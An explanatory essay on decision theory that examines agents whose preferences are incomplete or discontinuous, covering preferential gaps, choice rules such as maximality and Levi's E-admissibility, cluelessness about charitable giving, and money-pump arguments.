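# What goes wrong for an agent whose preferences are incomplete or discontinuous

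## What do completeness and continuity demand of an agent?

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. An agent that follows the theory assigns every outcome a number, called its utility, weights each utility by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. The theory rests on a few assumptions about preference, called axioms, two of which have long been disputed. Completeness requires the agent to be able to rank any two options. Continuity requires that no outcome be so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it determines a choice. People seem to violate both axioms, since they find some options impossible to compare and insist that certain things are not worth risking at any odds. Some philosophers hold that an agent who violates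 either axiom is irrational, and some AI safety researchers have argued that capable AI systems will come to satisfy all the axioms because they would otherwise lose out. Others reject both claims.

### Four axioms and a theorem

In this theory, an agent ranks prospects, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. A raffle ticket with a one per cent chance of winning a car is a prospect, and so is getting the car for certain.

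The basic relation between prospects is weak preference, where X ≽ Y means that the agent prefers X at least as much as Y. If X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X, the agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y. If both X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X, the agent is indifferent, written X ~ Y. If neither holds, there is a preferential gap between X and Y.

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on these preferences. A common modern version has four axioms, in which pX + (1−p)Z stands for the mixture that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise.

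1. Completeness: for all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
2. Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
3. Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z, for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
4. Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z.

Completeness rules out preferential gaps. Independence requires the agent to ignore whatever two prospects have in common when comparing them. It has drawn much of the criticism because many people violate it in an example that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. But an agent can satisfy both transitivity and independence and still violate completeness or continuity.

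Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u assigns numbers to outcomes so that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. The expected utility of X is the sum, over all outcomes o, of u(o) times the probability of o in X. An agent who breaks even one axiom has no such function. When the function exists, it is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale. The theorem doesn't require the agent to calculate anything or establish that an agent ought to satisfy the axioms.

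The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates how to measure utility with an agent who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1. To find Bangkok's utility, we compare it with a lottery that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. If the agent is indifferent between Bangkok and the lottery when p is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4.

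The measurement depends on both disputed axioms. Suppose the agent prefers Bangkok when p is below 0.6 and the lottery when p is above 0.8, but in between neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent. Its preferences are then incomplete, and no single number can represent Bangkok's utility. Or suppose the agent prefers Bangkok at every p below 1, as if any chance of Amsterdam were intolerable. Bangkok's utility would then have to exceed every number below 1, so it would be at least as high as Cardiff's, yet the agent prefers Cardiff. These preferences are discontinuous, and no utility function fits them either.

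### Telling a gap from a tie

Suppose that an agent can have either a Fabergé egg or a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. The agent might be indifferent, or its preferences might have a gap. Adding a dollar to the egg can show which. An agent that is indifferent between two piles of ten dollars will prefer whichever pile gets an extra dollar. If the agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but not to the album, then its preferences have a gap.

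The egg with a dollar is a sweetening of the egg, meaning that it is certainly better in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. The egg at the cost of a dollar is a souring. Gustafsson's definition of a gap requires that it survive some sourings, because otherwise the distinction between gaps and indifference would not matter. Relabelling all the indifferences of an agent who obeys expected utility theory as gaps would not make its preferences any more exploitable.

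Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Ruth Chang, who has done the most to develop it, uses the example of a career in law and a career in philosophy, with $1,000 added to the lawyer's pay. In our example, the agent prefers neither the egg nor the album to the other. It prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but it does not prefer the egg with a dollar to the album. If it were indifferent between the egg and the album, transitivity would require it to prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, which it does not. So the agent is not indifferent between the egg and the album, and its preferences have a gap.

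The argument assumes transitivity, but Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that one can assume completeness instead. An agent that prefers neither the egg nor the album must then be indifferent between them, and the other two judgements show that its preferences are not transitive. The example alone gives no reason to reject one axiom rather than the other. Raleigh also finds a way to keep both in the work of Donald Regan. On this view, a fully rational agent would never settle on these three judgements, and would only be uncertain which option was better. Raleigh's point is correct, but it weakens the case against expected utility theory less than it may seem to, because an agent that does hold the three judgements breaks one axiom or the other, and so no utility function represents its preferences.

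Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, worked out exactly how much transitivity the test requires. They noticed that a sweetening is only one of three changes that would serve. One can also sour an option, or replace it with a variant that the agent likes exactly as much. Their music lover is indifferent between two Bob Dylan concerts and has no strict preference between the first concert and a performance of *Tristan und Isolde*, but she prefers the second concert to the opera. Each version of the test establishes a gap if and only if one particular fragment of transitivity holds among the three options:

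- with a sweetening, X ≻ Y and Y ~ Z must imply X ≻ Z;
- with a souring, X ~ Y and Y ≻ Z must imply X ≻ Z;
- with a neutral variant, X ~ Y and Y ~ Z must imply X ~ Z.

Van Hees and colleagues then argued that such cases need not make rational choice impossible. The agent's three judgements are compatible with a complete ranking that has no cycles of strict preference. Such a ranking always has at least one option in any finite set that is at least as good as all the rest, so the agent can still choose a best one. If the ranking is incomplete, it can still meet Suzumura consistency, which requires that whenever a chain of weak preferences leads from X to Y, the agent does not strictly prefer Y to X. The complete ranking fails this condition. In the case of the egg, it makes the egg as good as the album, the album at least as good as the egg with a dollar, and the egg with a dollar better than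 the egg. Van Hees and colleagues concluded that the tests may reveal a problem for rational choice only if the agent's preferences are complete. This follows if Suzumura consistency is enough for rational choice, but that is open to challenge, because gaps in an agent's preferences may permit a series of choices that leaves it paying for what it already had.

### "The agent has to choose something"

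A reader may object that an agent offered the egg and the album will take one of them, and that it prefers whichever it takes. This is true by definition if preferences merely represent choice behaviour, a view called revealed preference that is popular among economists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that completeness then holds automatically, so long as the agent cannot avoid choosing.

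But a single choice is compatible with a strict preference, with indifference and with a gap, since the agent takes something in all three cases. The difference can show only over several choices. An agent with a gap may take the egg on Monday and the album on Tuesday, and may keep alternating after someone adds a dollar to the egg, although it never takes the plain egg when the egg with a dollar is available. An agent that always followed a complete and transitive ranking could not choose this way.

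Von Neumann and Morgenstern meant more by preference than a choice. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, quote them imagining an individual who, for any two events, "possesses a clear intuition of preference". Cailloux and Destercke take this to mean an attraction that stays the same over a reasonable span of time and through irrelevant changes in context, and people often fall short of that standard. In one experiment they report, the psychologist Amos Tversky and colleagues described two programmes for a polluted beach, a complete clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly, 48 per cent took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make two programmes equally good, and their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up in only 12 per cent of cases.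 One can keep completeness by counting only choices in one fixed format as preferences, but another, equally reasonable format would have produced a different ranking.

Completeness is less demanding than it sounds, because an agent need not already have an opinion on every pair of prospects. Gustafsson understands a preference as a disposition to arrive at a certain ranking if one were to compare the two options. He compares this to a pocket calculator, which stores no list of sums but can work out any sum on request. An agent violates completeness when it finishes comparing two options and still has no ranking of them.

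### No outcome beyond all odds

Continuity concerns only risk. Gustafsson illustrates it with someone who prefers two candy bars to one and prefers either to sudden death. An agent that satisfies all four axioms can share that ranking. The person violates continuity by also refusing to accept any chance of sudden death, however small, for a second candy bar.

Continuity allows an agent to be extremely averse to death. Suppose one candy bar has a utility of 1, two bars have a utility of 2, and death has a utility of minus one billion. The agent accepts a gamble on a second bar when the risk of death is below about one in a billion and refuses it when the risk is higher. Continuity requires only that some such threshold exist. If the other three axioms hold, an agent can lack a threshold in two ways. It may refuse every mixture that contains the worst outcome, such as any risk of death for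 a second candy bar, or it may accept every mixture that contains the best one, such as giving up a sure good for any chance of eternal life.

Defenders of the continuity axiom often point out that people who claim they would never risk their lives for $10 will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. This is good evidence that few people live by such a preference, but weaker evidence that nobody reasonably could. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz reply in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005) that the objection to continuity as a requirement of rationality stands as long as refusing the tiny risk can be reasonable.

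The usual way to violate continuity is to have a lexical preference, which ranks options by a first goal and uses a second goal only to break exact ties. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter of a word matters only between words that share the first. Some moral views seem to have this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an absolute prohibition on killing an innocent person, which one might model as a ranking in which whether the agent kills takes priority over everything else.

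### What takes the place of the utility function

A single utility function cannot represent an agent with incomplete preferences, because it would rank every pair of options, including those the agent leaves unranked. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's without using the axiom. In a 1964 correction, Aumann reported that one of the theorems was false as stated, but that it held if a finite number of linear functions defined the preference order, or under a stronger version of the continuity assumption.

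The form now in general use comes from the economists Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. In place of one function there is a set of them, and X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y under every function in the set. Where two functions disagree, there is a gap. Two functions are enough for the egg and the album:

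- u₁: egg 10, egg with a dollar 11, album 6
- u₂: egg 4, egg with a dollar 5, album 8

The egg scores higher than the album under u₁ and lower under u₂, so the agent has no preference between them, and adding a dollar to the egg changes neither comparison. The egg with a dollar scores higher than the plain egg under both functions, so the agent prefers it. Each function alone gives a complete ranking. Here each ranking is also a completion, meaning that it keeps all the agent's strict preferences and fills in the gaps. Many decision theorists, following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, ask only that a rational agent's preferences could be completed without violating the other requirements.

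If continuity fails and the other axioms hold, what replaces the utility function is a list. Melvin Hausner worked out the theory in 1954, and Peter Fishburn later gave a short, direct derivation in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971). As Blume et al., in *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty*, describe it, each gamble receives a vector of expected utilities, one for each function on the list, and the agent prefers the gamble with the higher number in the first place where the two vectors differ. For the lover of candy bars, let the first entry be the probability of survival and the second the expected number of bars:

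- one bar for certain: (1, 1)
- two bars with probability 0.999999, otherwise death: (0.999999, 1.999998)

The first entries differ, so the agent takes the single bar without consulting the second entry, and it would do the same for a billion bars.

Both kinds of agent thus have several utilities instead of the orthodox agent's one, but they combine them differently. If an agent treats the numbers for the egg and the album as a list with u₁ first, it can rank the two. It prefers the egg, which scores 10 under u₁ to the album's 6, and would still prefer it if the album scored eight million under u₂.

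Neither kind of agent can simply choose the option with the highest expected utility, and four problems might follow. The agent may be unable to act, because its preferences don't single out an option. It may suffer a sure loss, ending a series of exchanges with the egg but a dollar poorer than if it had made none. It may forgo a gain. For example, an agent that declines to swap the egg for the album, because it does not prefer the album, misses a later chance to swap the album for the egg and a dollar. And it may handle risk badly, for instance by spending all it has to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of death. Avoiding one of these problems can cause another. Refusing every exchange across a gap in its preferences protects the agent from the sure loss but also prevents it from collecting the extra dollar.

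## Can an agent with incomplete preferences act at all?

In an old story, a donkey stands midway between two identical bales of hay. It has no reason to walk to one rather than the other, so it stays where it is and starves. Philosophers call it Buridan's ass, after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan. The story suggests the objection that an agent with incomplete preferences will freeze, because it cannot choose between options it cannot rank. Textbook decision theory does little to answer this objection. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) pointed out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that the orthodox theory gives no advice to such agents, although incomplete preferences are common in ordinary life.

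The donkey in the story is indifferent between the bales. It would have a preferential gap instead if it were choosing between hay and oats, had no preference between them, and still had no preference after we added a handful of hay.

### Optimal and maximal options

The donkey can eat the hay, eat the oats, or stay put and starve. It prefers either meal to starving. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes two standards for choosing. An option is optimal if the agent likes it at least as much as every other available option. An option is maximal if the agent prefers no available option to it. None of the donkey's options is optimal, because it does not like the hay at least as much as the oats, or the oats at least as much as the hay, and starving is worse than both. But the hay and the oats are both maximal, and starving is not. The rule of maximality allows an agent to choose any maximal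 option, so the donkey may eat either meal but may not starve.

Sen (1997) stressed in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people often have to choose even if they have not finished judging their options. In a later lecture, *Reason and Justice*, he added that reasoning about a choice can properly end with a maximal option that is not optimal.

A finite set of options always contains a maximal one if the agent's strict preferences are acyclic, meaning they never lead in a circle. An agent that starts with any option and keeps switching to one it prefers will never return to an option it has left, because its preferences are acyclic. Since the set is finite, the agent must eventually reach an option to which it prefers no other, and that option is maximal. Gaps in the agent's preferences don't affect this argument, which uses only strict preferences.

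Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) shows that, with finitely many alternatives, there is always a maximal option (one to which the agent strictly prefers no other) if and only if the agent's strict preferences are acyclic. There is always an optimal option (one the agent considers at least as good as every other) if and only if its preferences are also complete. An agent with incomplete but acyclic preferences can therefore be left with nothing to choose only if it insists on an optimal option. Bradley considers this requirement too strict, because it should normally be permissible to choose either of two options that one cannot compare. With infinitely many options there may be no maximal one, as when an agent can have any sum of money it names, but an agent with complete preferences has the same problem.

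Bradley found a fault in maximality, which appears when preferences are not transitive. A teacher knows her pupils' marks only to within a range, and treats overlapping ranges as equal. She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is clearly better at maths and their ranges in English overlap. She ranks Bob and Carol equal, because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and she leaves the two unranked. If she has one prize to give, maximality allows her to give it to Carol, since she ranks nobody above Carol. But it doesn't allow her to give it to Bob, since she ranks Ann above him, even though she considers Bob and Carol equally good. Bradley's own rule, strong maximality, also removes any option that the agent considers equal to one already removed, which leaves only Ann. If the agent's preferences are transitive, the two rules never differ.

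Jitendranath (2024) argued in *Optimization and Beyond* that an option's being maximal is not enough to justify choosing it when a gap in the agent's preferences leaves no option optimal. On this view, the agent faces a hard choice, meaning that no choice is rationally justified. The main example is Sophie's Choice, in which a Nazi guard tells a mother that only one of her two children will live and that she must decide which. Both options are maximal, so by Sen's standard she can justifiably choose either, which Jitendranath finds counterintuitive. But Sophie's situation would be horrific even if she had a permissible choice. She may rightly feel that she has wronged the child she does not save, but she still has good reason to save one if both children would die if she refused to decide.

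Jitendranath also gives a formal argument. Suppose a set of options presents no hard choice, and neither does the choice between a new option and whatever the agent would select from the set. Then adding the new option should not create a hard choice. Under maximality, two options never present a hard choice, because at least one of them is always maximal. So we can build any set one option at a time without creating a hard choice, which contradicts the assumption that some choices are hard.

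The proof is valid, but it does not depend on gaps. A defender of maximality can reply that hard choices exist and arise from cyclic preferences. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then every pair contains a maximal option but the set of three does not, so adding an option can create a hard choice.

### Picking, waiting and keeping the default

If several options are maximal, the agent still has to select one. In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing (selecting an option for a reason that favours it over the others) from picking (selecting one without such a reason). Shoppers pick when they take one of many identical cans of soup from a shelf. An agent with a gap in its preferences can also pick, by tossing a coin or taking the nearest option.

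Seamus Bradley argued in *Pick the sugar* that picking across a gap differs from picking a can of soup, because some ways of doing it are more rational than others. An agent that ignores its earlier picks can lose money over a series of choices, so Bradley denies that every maximal option is permissible. He builds on Ruth Chang's view that an agent whose reasons have run out can create a new reason by an act of will. On either account, the agent can act when it faces a single choice.

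The agent might instead put off the decision, which makes sense if it expects to learn something or has not finished comparing the options. But if its preferences are truly incomplete, time alone will not complete them, and waiting can lead to a worse outcome. A town council that cannot rank a library and a swimming pool may miss the deadline for its grant and get neither, which it likes less than getting either one. Keeping a default does not go against the agent's preferences if the default is maximal, as when someone who cannot rank her present job and a new one stays where she is. She may still miss later opportunities if she only ever moves to a job she strictly prefers to her current one.

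An agent may even pay to wait for no benefit. The earlier agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album has two utility functions, which give the egg 10 and 4 and the album 6 and 8. Losing a dollar subtracts 1 under each. If the agent can postpone the decision by a day for a dollar, waiting and then taking the egg scores 9 and 3, which is worse under both functions than taking the egg now. Waiting and then taking the album scores 5 and 7, which is worse under both than taking the album now, so neither waiting plan is maximal.

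But suppose the agent cannot predict what it will pick tomorrow, and gives the egg and the album an even chance. Waiting then has expected scores of 7 and 5. Taking the egg now is worse than waiting under the second function, and taking the album now is worse under the first, so waiting is maximal and the agent may pay the dollar. It can avoid this mistake by also considering a coin toss today between the egg and the album, which has expected scores of 8 and 6 and so beats waiting under both functions.

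### Levi's stricter rule

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule that excludes the paid delay even without the coin. An agent may choose an option only if it is best under at least one utility function in the set that represents the agent's preferences. Levi calls such an option E-admissible. Waiting fails this test because the egg is best under the first function and the album is best under the second.

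In Levi (2006), *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, two allied leaders called George and Tony have to agree on a policy for the Iraq War. They value the possible outcomes alike but disagree about the probabilities, so each leader's view supplies one expected utility function for the joint decision. The following scores fit Levi's description:

- staying the course: George 10, Tony 0
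- leaving at once: George 0, Tony 10
- phased withdrawal: George 4, Tony 4

Phased withdrawal is maximal because neither of the other policies beats it under both functions. But it is not best under George's function, which ranks staying first, or Tony's, which ranks leaving first. It is also not best under any weighted average of the two. If George's function has weight w, between 0 and 1, and Tony's has weight 1−w, staying scores 10w, leaving scores 10(1−w) and phased withdrawal scores 4. Either w or 1−w is at least a half, so either staying or leaving scores at least 5. Levi's rule therefore forbids phased withdrawal.

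If phased withdrawal scored 6 under both functions, it would be best whenever w was between 0.4 and 0.6. Levi holds that, when the leaders disagree only about probabilities, every weighting of their views should also be admissible, so the rule would allow this compromise. Without that addition, the rule would be hard to accept, because the leaders would have to reject even a policy that scored 9 under both functions.

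Maximality is far more lenient, and would allow phased withdrawal even if the policy scored only 1 under both functions. Levi cites maximality as an example of how weakening the standards of rationality can lead to their "intolerable abandonment". Seamus Bradley wants to allow an option that comes near the top under every function but first under none. Such an option is a good objection to Levi's rule if the weightings are not admissible, but it gives little support to a policy that scores 4 out of 10 under both functions.

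Levi's rule has its own drawback, because what it permits depends heavily on which options are available. Phased withdrawal is permissible if the only alternative is staying, since it is then best under Tony's function, and also if the only alternative is leaving. But it is impermissible when all three policies are available. An agent therefore cannot apply the rule by comparing options two at a time, as it can with maximality.

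The disagreement shrinks if the agent can randomise. Tossing a coin between staying and leaving has an expected score of 5 under both functions, which beats phased withdrawal, so phased withdrawal is no longer maximal. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, describes a general result by the statistician Peter Walley. If the agent can choose any mixture of its options, and its set of probability functions contains every weighted average of its members and includes its boundary, then the two rules permit the same options. The paper also shows that the rules can permit different options if part of the boundary is missing.

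### When too much is permissible

An agent that follows maximality can act, but critics may object that the rule gives it hardly any guidance. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, illustrated this problem with a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes mosquito nets for about $4.50 each, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saved a young child's life for about every $4,500. Mogensen argued that maximality permits people who want to do as much good as possible to give to either charity, even though the choice looks easy to most of them.

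In this case the gap comes from the agent's beliefs, not its values. The agent cares only about the total good, for everyone and at all times. But the far future makes up so much of this total that it outweighs the lives saved today, and nobody knows how a donation will affect it. Saving children may enlarge the population, or it may shrink it, because parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. A larger population may damage the environment or speed up invention. Any of these effects could slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, a donation that saved one child would do more harm than good if it raised the risk of extinction by more than one in ten thousand trillion.

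Our evidence cannot settle probabilities of that size. Mogensen therefore represents the agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions, which works like the set of utility functions for the egg and the album. If even one function favours Make-A-Wish, the agent does not prefer the nets. This would still be true if the nets saved twice as many children per dollar, because the improvement would be tiny compared with the uncertainty about the far future.

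Mogensen expects similar results for GiveWell's other top charities. He also doubts that projects aimed directly at the far future would do better, since there is little evidence that they work. Maximality still excludes an option when another is better under every function, but if the uncertainty is this deep, few pairs of real actions will meet that condition. Mogensen admits he cannot prove that a rational agent's probabilities must be so spread out, and he does not insist that maximality is correct. He is even inclined to believe that effective altruists, who try to give where their money will do the most good, are right about which charities are better. But he knows of no decision theory that supports their ranking and also takes the uncertainty seriously.

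One reply is that the agent should use a single best estimate of each probability and maximise expected value, so that it can always rank its options. Mogensen calls this the Naïve Response, because a precise figure for the effect of mosquito nets on human extinction greatly understates how uncertain we are. Defenders of precise probabilities can answer that even a rough guess uses the available evidence, unlike an arbitrary pick. They still have to explain why the agent should adopt one guess rather than another that fits the evidence equally well.

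The agent could also adopt Levi's rule, which excludes an option if every function favours some alternative to it. Maximality excludes an option only if a single alternative beats it under every function. The two rules always agree when the agent has only two charities to choose from, but they might disagree when there are more. Suppose that Make-A-Wish beats the nets under some function because population growth looks harmful under that function. A charity that supports family planning would probably do better still under the same function. If every function favours some alternative over Make-A-Wish in this way, Levi's rule excludes it, even if maximality does not. Mogensen is not sure that suitable alternatives exist, since many programmes that seemed sensible have achieved nothing or made things worse. Even if they do, Levi's rule might exclude Make-A-Wish but still permit both nets and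 family planning.

Mogensen also objects that Levi's rule conflicts with a common kind of caution. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function gives both preferred bets a higher expected value than their alternatives. But each choice is between only two bets, where Levi's rule and maximality agree, so Levi's rule permits each choice on its own. The objection succeeds only if the agent has to use the same probability function for both choices.

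Other rules rank options using the whole set of functions. A very cautious agent can rank each option by its lowest expected value under any of them. This rule often favours compromises, and in the case of George and Tony it would select phased withdrawal, the one policy that Levi forbids. Mogensen replies that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely does not require it.

Ranking each option by the midpoint between its lowest and highest expected values is less pessimistic, but the result can depend on events that the choice does not affect. Suppose that option A has expected values of 4, 0 and 0 under three probability functions, and option B has 1, 1 and 1. The midpoints are 2 for A and 1 for B, so the agent prefers A. Now include a distant event that the agent cannot influence, with expected values of 0, 10 and −10. The totals become 4, 10 and −10 for A, and 1, 11 and −9 for B.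 The midpoints are now 0 for A and 1 for B, so the agent prefers B, although the difference between A and B under each function is the same as before.

One can also accept Mogensen's conclusion and act on other moral reasons. His argument concerns an agent whose only aim is to bring about the best total outcome. Most people also care about keeping promises, helping those close to them and not harming others. Nobody needs to forecast the far future to know that it is wrong to torture a dog. A donor might think that a child in danger of dying has a stronger claim to help than a child who would enjoy a day as a superhero. That is a reason to pay for the nets whatever their long-run effects. It does not show that the nets do more good, so it is compatible with Mogensen's conclusion about impartial benevolence.

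Such reasons can settle the choice only if the agent keeps them separate from its estimate of the total good. If it adds them to that estimate, the uncertainty about the far future swamps them, as it does the dollar added to the egg. The agent has to use them after comparing outcomes has failed to produce a preference, and even then it can go wrong. Suppose that A+ has a better outcome than A, and B's outcome is not ranked against either, while the agent's other reasons favour A over B and B over A+. If it compares the options in pairs, it will prefer A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+, which is a cycle. It can avoid the cycle by first discarding every option whose outcome is worse than another's, which removes A, and then using its other reasons to choose B over A+.

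## Can an agent with incomplete preferences be made to pay for what it could have kept?

An agent with cyclic preferences can lose money because someone can charge it for each swap around the cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a dean who has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 a year. She would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it brings more prestige for slightly less pay, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean takes a $20 bribe each time he changes the contract. After three changes, the candidate has lost $60 and is back to her original contract, and the dean can repeat the process.

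Philosophers call such a sequence of offers a money pump. The agent pays for something it could have kept for free. The payment can be any loss the agent cares about, not only money. A convincing pump must also work on an agent that knows all the offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more doesn't show that an agent is irrational.

If the candidate knows what the dean will offer, she can escape by backward induction, which means predicting her later choices first and using those predictions to make the earlier ones. She predicts that once she has the associate professorship, she will pay to get the full one back. Accepting the associate professorship would therefore leave her with the full professorship and three bribes to pay, which she likes less than the assistant professorship. So she stops at the assistant professorship, having paid one bribe for a job she prefers to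 her original one.

The dean can get around this foresight by asking for the money at the start. He first offers her the full professorship immediately for $20. If she refuses, he offers her the associate professorship for nothing. If she refuses that too, she can choose between the assistant and the full professorship. She would take the assistant professorship at that last stage, so she would accept the associate professorship at the stage before, since she prefers it to the assistant one. Her first choice is therefore between the full professorship for $20 and the associate professorship, and she pays the $20. Yet she could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing both offers and then choosing it.

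Backward induction usually assumes that an agent would choose rationally, and trust itself to do so, even at points it could reach only by making a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, call this implausible. They show that a money pump against cyclic preferences doesn't need the assumption if every choice backward induction recommends ends the sequence, as in the dean's revised scheme.

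### A pump without a cycle

An agent with a preferential gap can lose money in a similar way without having any cycle in its preferences. The agent that cannot rank a Fabergé egg and a wedding album has two utility functions, and each dollar it pays subtracts 1 under both:

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| egg | 10 | 4 |
| egg at a cost of $1 | 9 | 3 |
| egg at a cost of $2 | 8 | 2 |
| album | 6 | 8 |
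| album at a cost of $1 | 5 | 7 |

The agent would rather pay less for the egg, but it has no preference between any version of the egg and any version of the album.

Suppose the agent owns the egg. An exploiter offers to swap it for the album and, if the agent accepts, offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and $1. *Money-Pump Arguments* traces this set-up to Ruth Chang's 1997 work and names it the Single-Souring Money Pump. An agent that considers each swap on its own may accept both and end up with its original egg and $1 less. An agent that is indifferent between the egg and the album may also accept the first swap, but it will refuse the second, because it prefers keeping the album to having the egg and $1 less.

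If the agent with the gap tosses a fair coin at each offer, it keeps the egg half the time, ends with the album a quarter of the time, and pays a dollar to end with the egg it started with a quarter of the time. This is a non-forcing pump because the agent's preferences permit each losing step but do not require it. In a forcing pump, such as the dean's revised scheme, the preferences require every step.

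Non-forcing pumps are poor schemes for an exploiter. The exploiter is as likely to end up only trading its album for the egg as it is to earn the dollar. If it values the album at more than a dollar above the egg, it loses on average. It would do better if it could repeat the offers, starting each time from whatever the agent holds. It would then average about 25 cents a round, and its earnings would eventually outweigh a single bad swap. But this works only if the agent keeps tossing coins after seeing that it loses money by doing so.

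The economist Peter Hammond published a money pump in 1988 that is harder to avoid. The agent must first choose between two branches. On one it can then take the album for free or the egg for $1, and on the other it can take the egg for free or the album for $1. Whichever branch it chooses, its preferences allow it to pay for something it could have had for free on the other. If it tosses a coin at each choice, it pays half the time. The pump is still non-forcing, because the agent's preferences also allow it to take the free item, and the exploiter may again end up with only a swap.

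### The precaution principle

An agent with foresight might avoid the Single-Souring Money Pump by refusing to give up the egg, and Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this. He uses a principle he calls Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, which applies when an agent can either take X now or move on to a later choice between Y and a soured version of X. If the agent knows what choices it faces and does not prefer Y to the soured X, it must take X now. In the pump, X is the egg and Y is the album, so the agent must keep the egg.

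The derivation has five steps:

1. It is irrational to swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg at a cost of $1.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. Paying the dollar is not irrational once the agent has the album, because the free egg is no longer available and the agent does not prefer the album to the egg at a cost of $1.
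4. So if the agent makes both swaps, giving up the egg was the irrational choice.
5. Whether a choice is rational may depend on what the agent expects to do later, but not on what it will in fact do. So giving up the egg is irrational even if the agent will keep the album.

Step 3 relies on decision-tree separability, the assumption that what is rational at a point of choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. The surprising conclusion is that the agent may normally swap the egg for the album, but not if someone will later offer it a bad trade, even if it will turn that trade down.

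The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has challenged step 2. Suppose the agent is undecided between two complete rankings, such as those given by u₁ and u₂. Taking the album is acceptable because u₂ favours it, and paying $1 to swap the album for the egg is acceptable because u₁ favours that. Only the sequence is irrational, since both functions rank keeping the egg above having the egg and $1 less. Gustafsson replies that a ban on the sequence would be useless in practice unless it ruled out some particular choice, because nobody can make a sequence of choices all at once. This reply depends on separability. Without separability, an agent that remembers giving up the egg has a reason to refuse to pay to get it back, and the ban on the sequence rules out that payment.

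### Four offers and a certain loss

The precaution principle protects the agent from the Single-Souring Money Pump, but Gustafsson uses the same principle to build a forcing pump, the Precaution Money Pump. The agent owns the egg and knows that it will receive up to four offers:

| Offer | If the agent accepts, it gets | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the egg at a cost of $1 | it goes on to offer 2 |
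| 2 | the egg at a cost of $2 | it goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | the album | it goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | the album at a cost of $1 | it keeps the egg |

An agent that refuses all four offers keeps the egg and pays nothing. To see what Gustafsson's principles require, we start from the end.

At offer 4, the agent has no preference between the album at a cost of $1 and the egg, so it might choose either.

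At offer 3, the agent can take the album for free. If it goes on, it will get either the album at a cost of $1, which is worse than getting it for free, or the egg, which it does not prefer to the album. By the precaution principle, it must take the album.

At offer 2, the agent can therefore predict that refusing will lead to the album. It has no preference between the album and the egg at a cost of $2, so it might again choose either.

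At offer 1, the agent can take the egg for $1. If it goes on, it will get either the egg for $2, which is worse, or the album, which it does not prefer to the egg for $1. By the precaution principle, it must pay the dollar.

So the agent pays for the egg it already has, and the exploiter takes no risk. The exploitation depends on offer 3, where the precaution principle requires the agent to take the album, so the agent can't expect to end up with the free egg. If the agent could rationally refuse the album, refusing offer 1 might lead to the free egg, which it prefers to the egg at a cost of $1, and the principle would no longer require it to pay.

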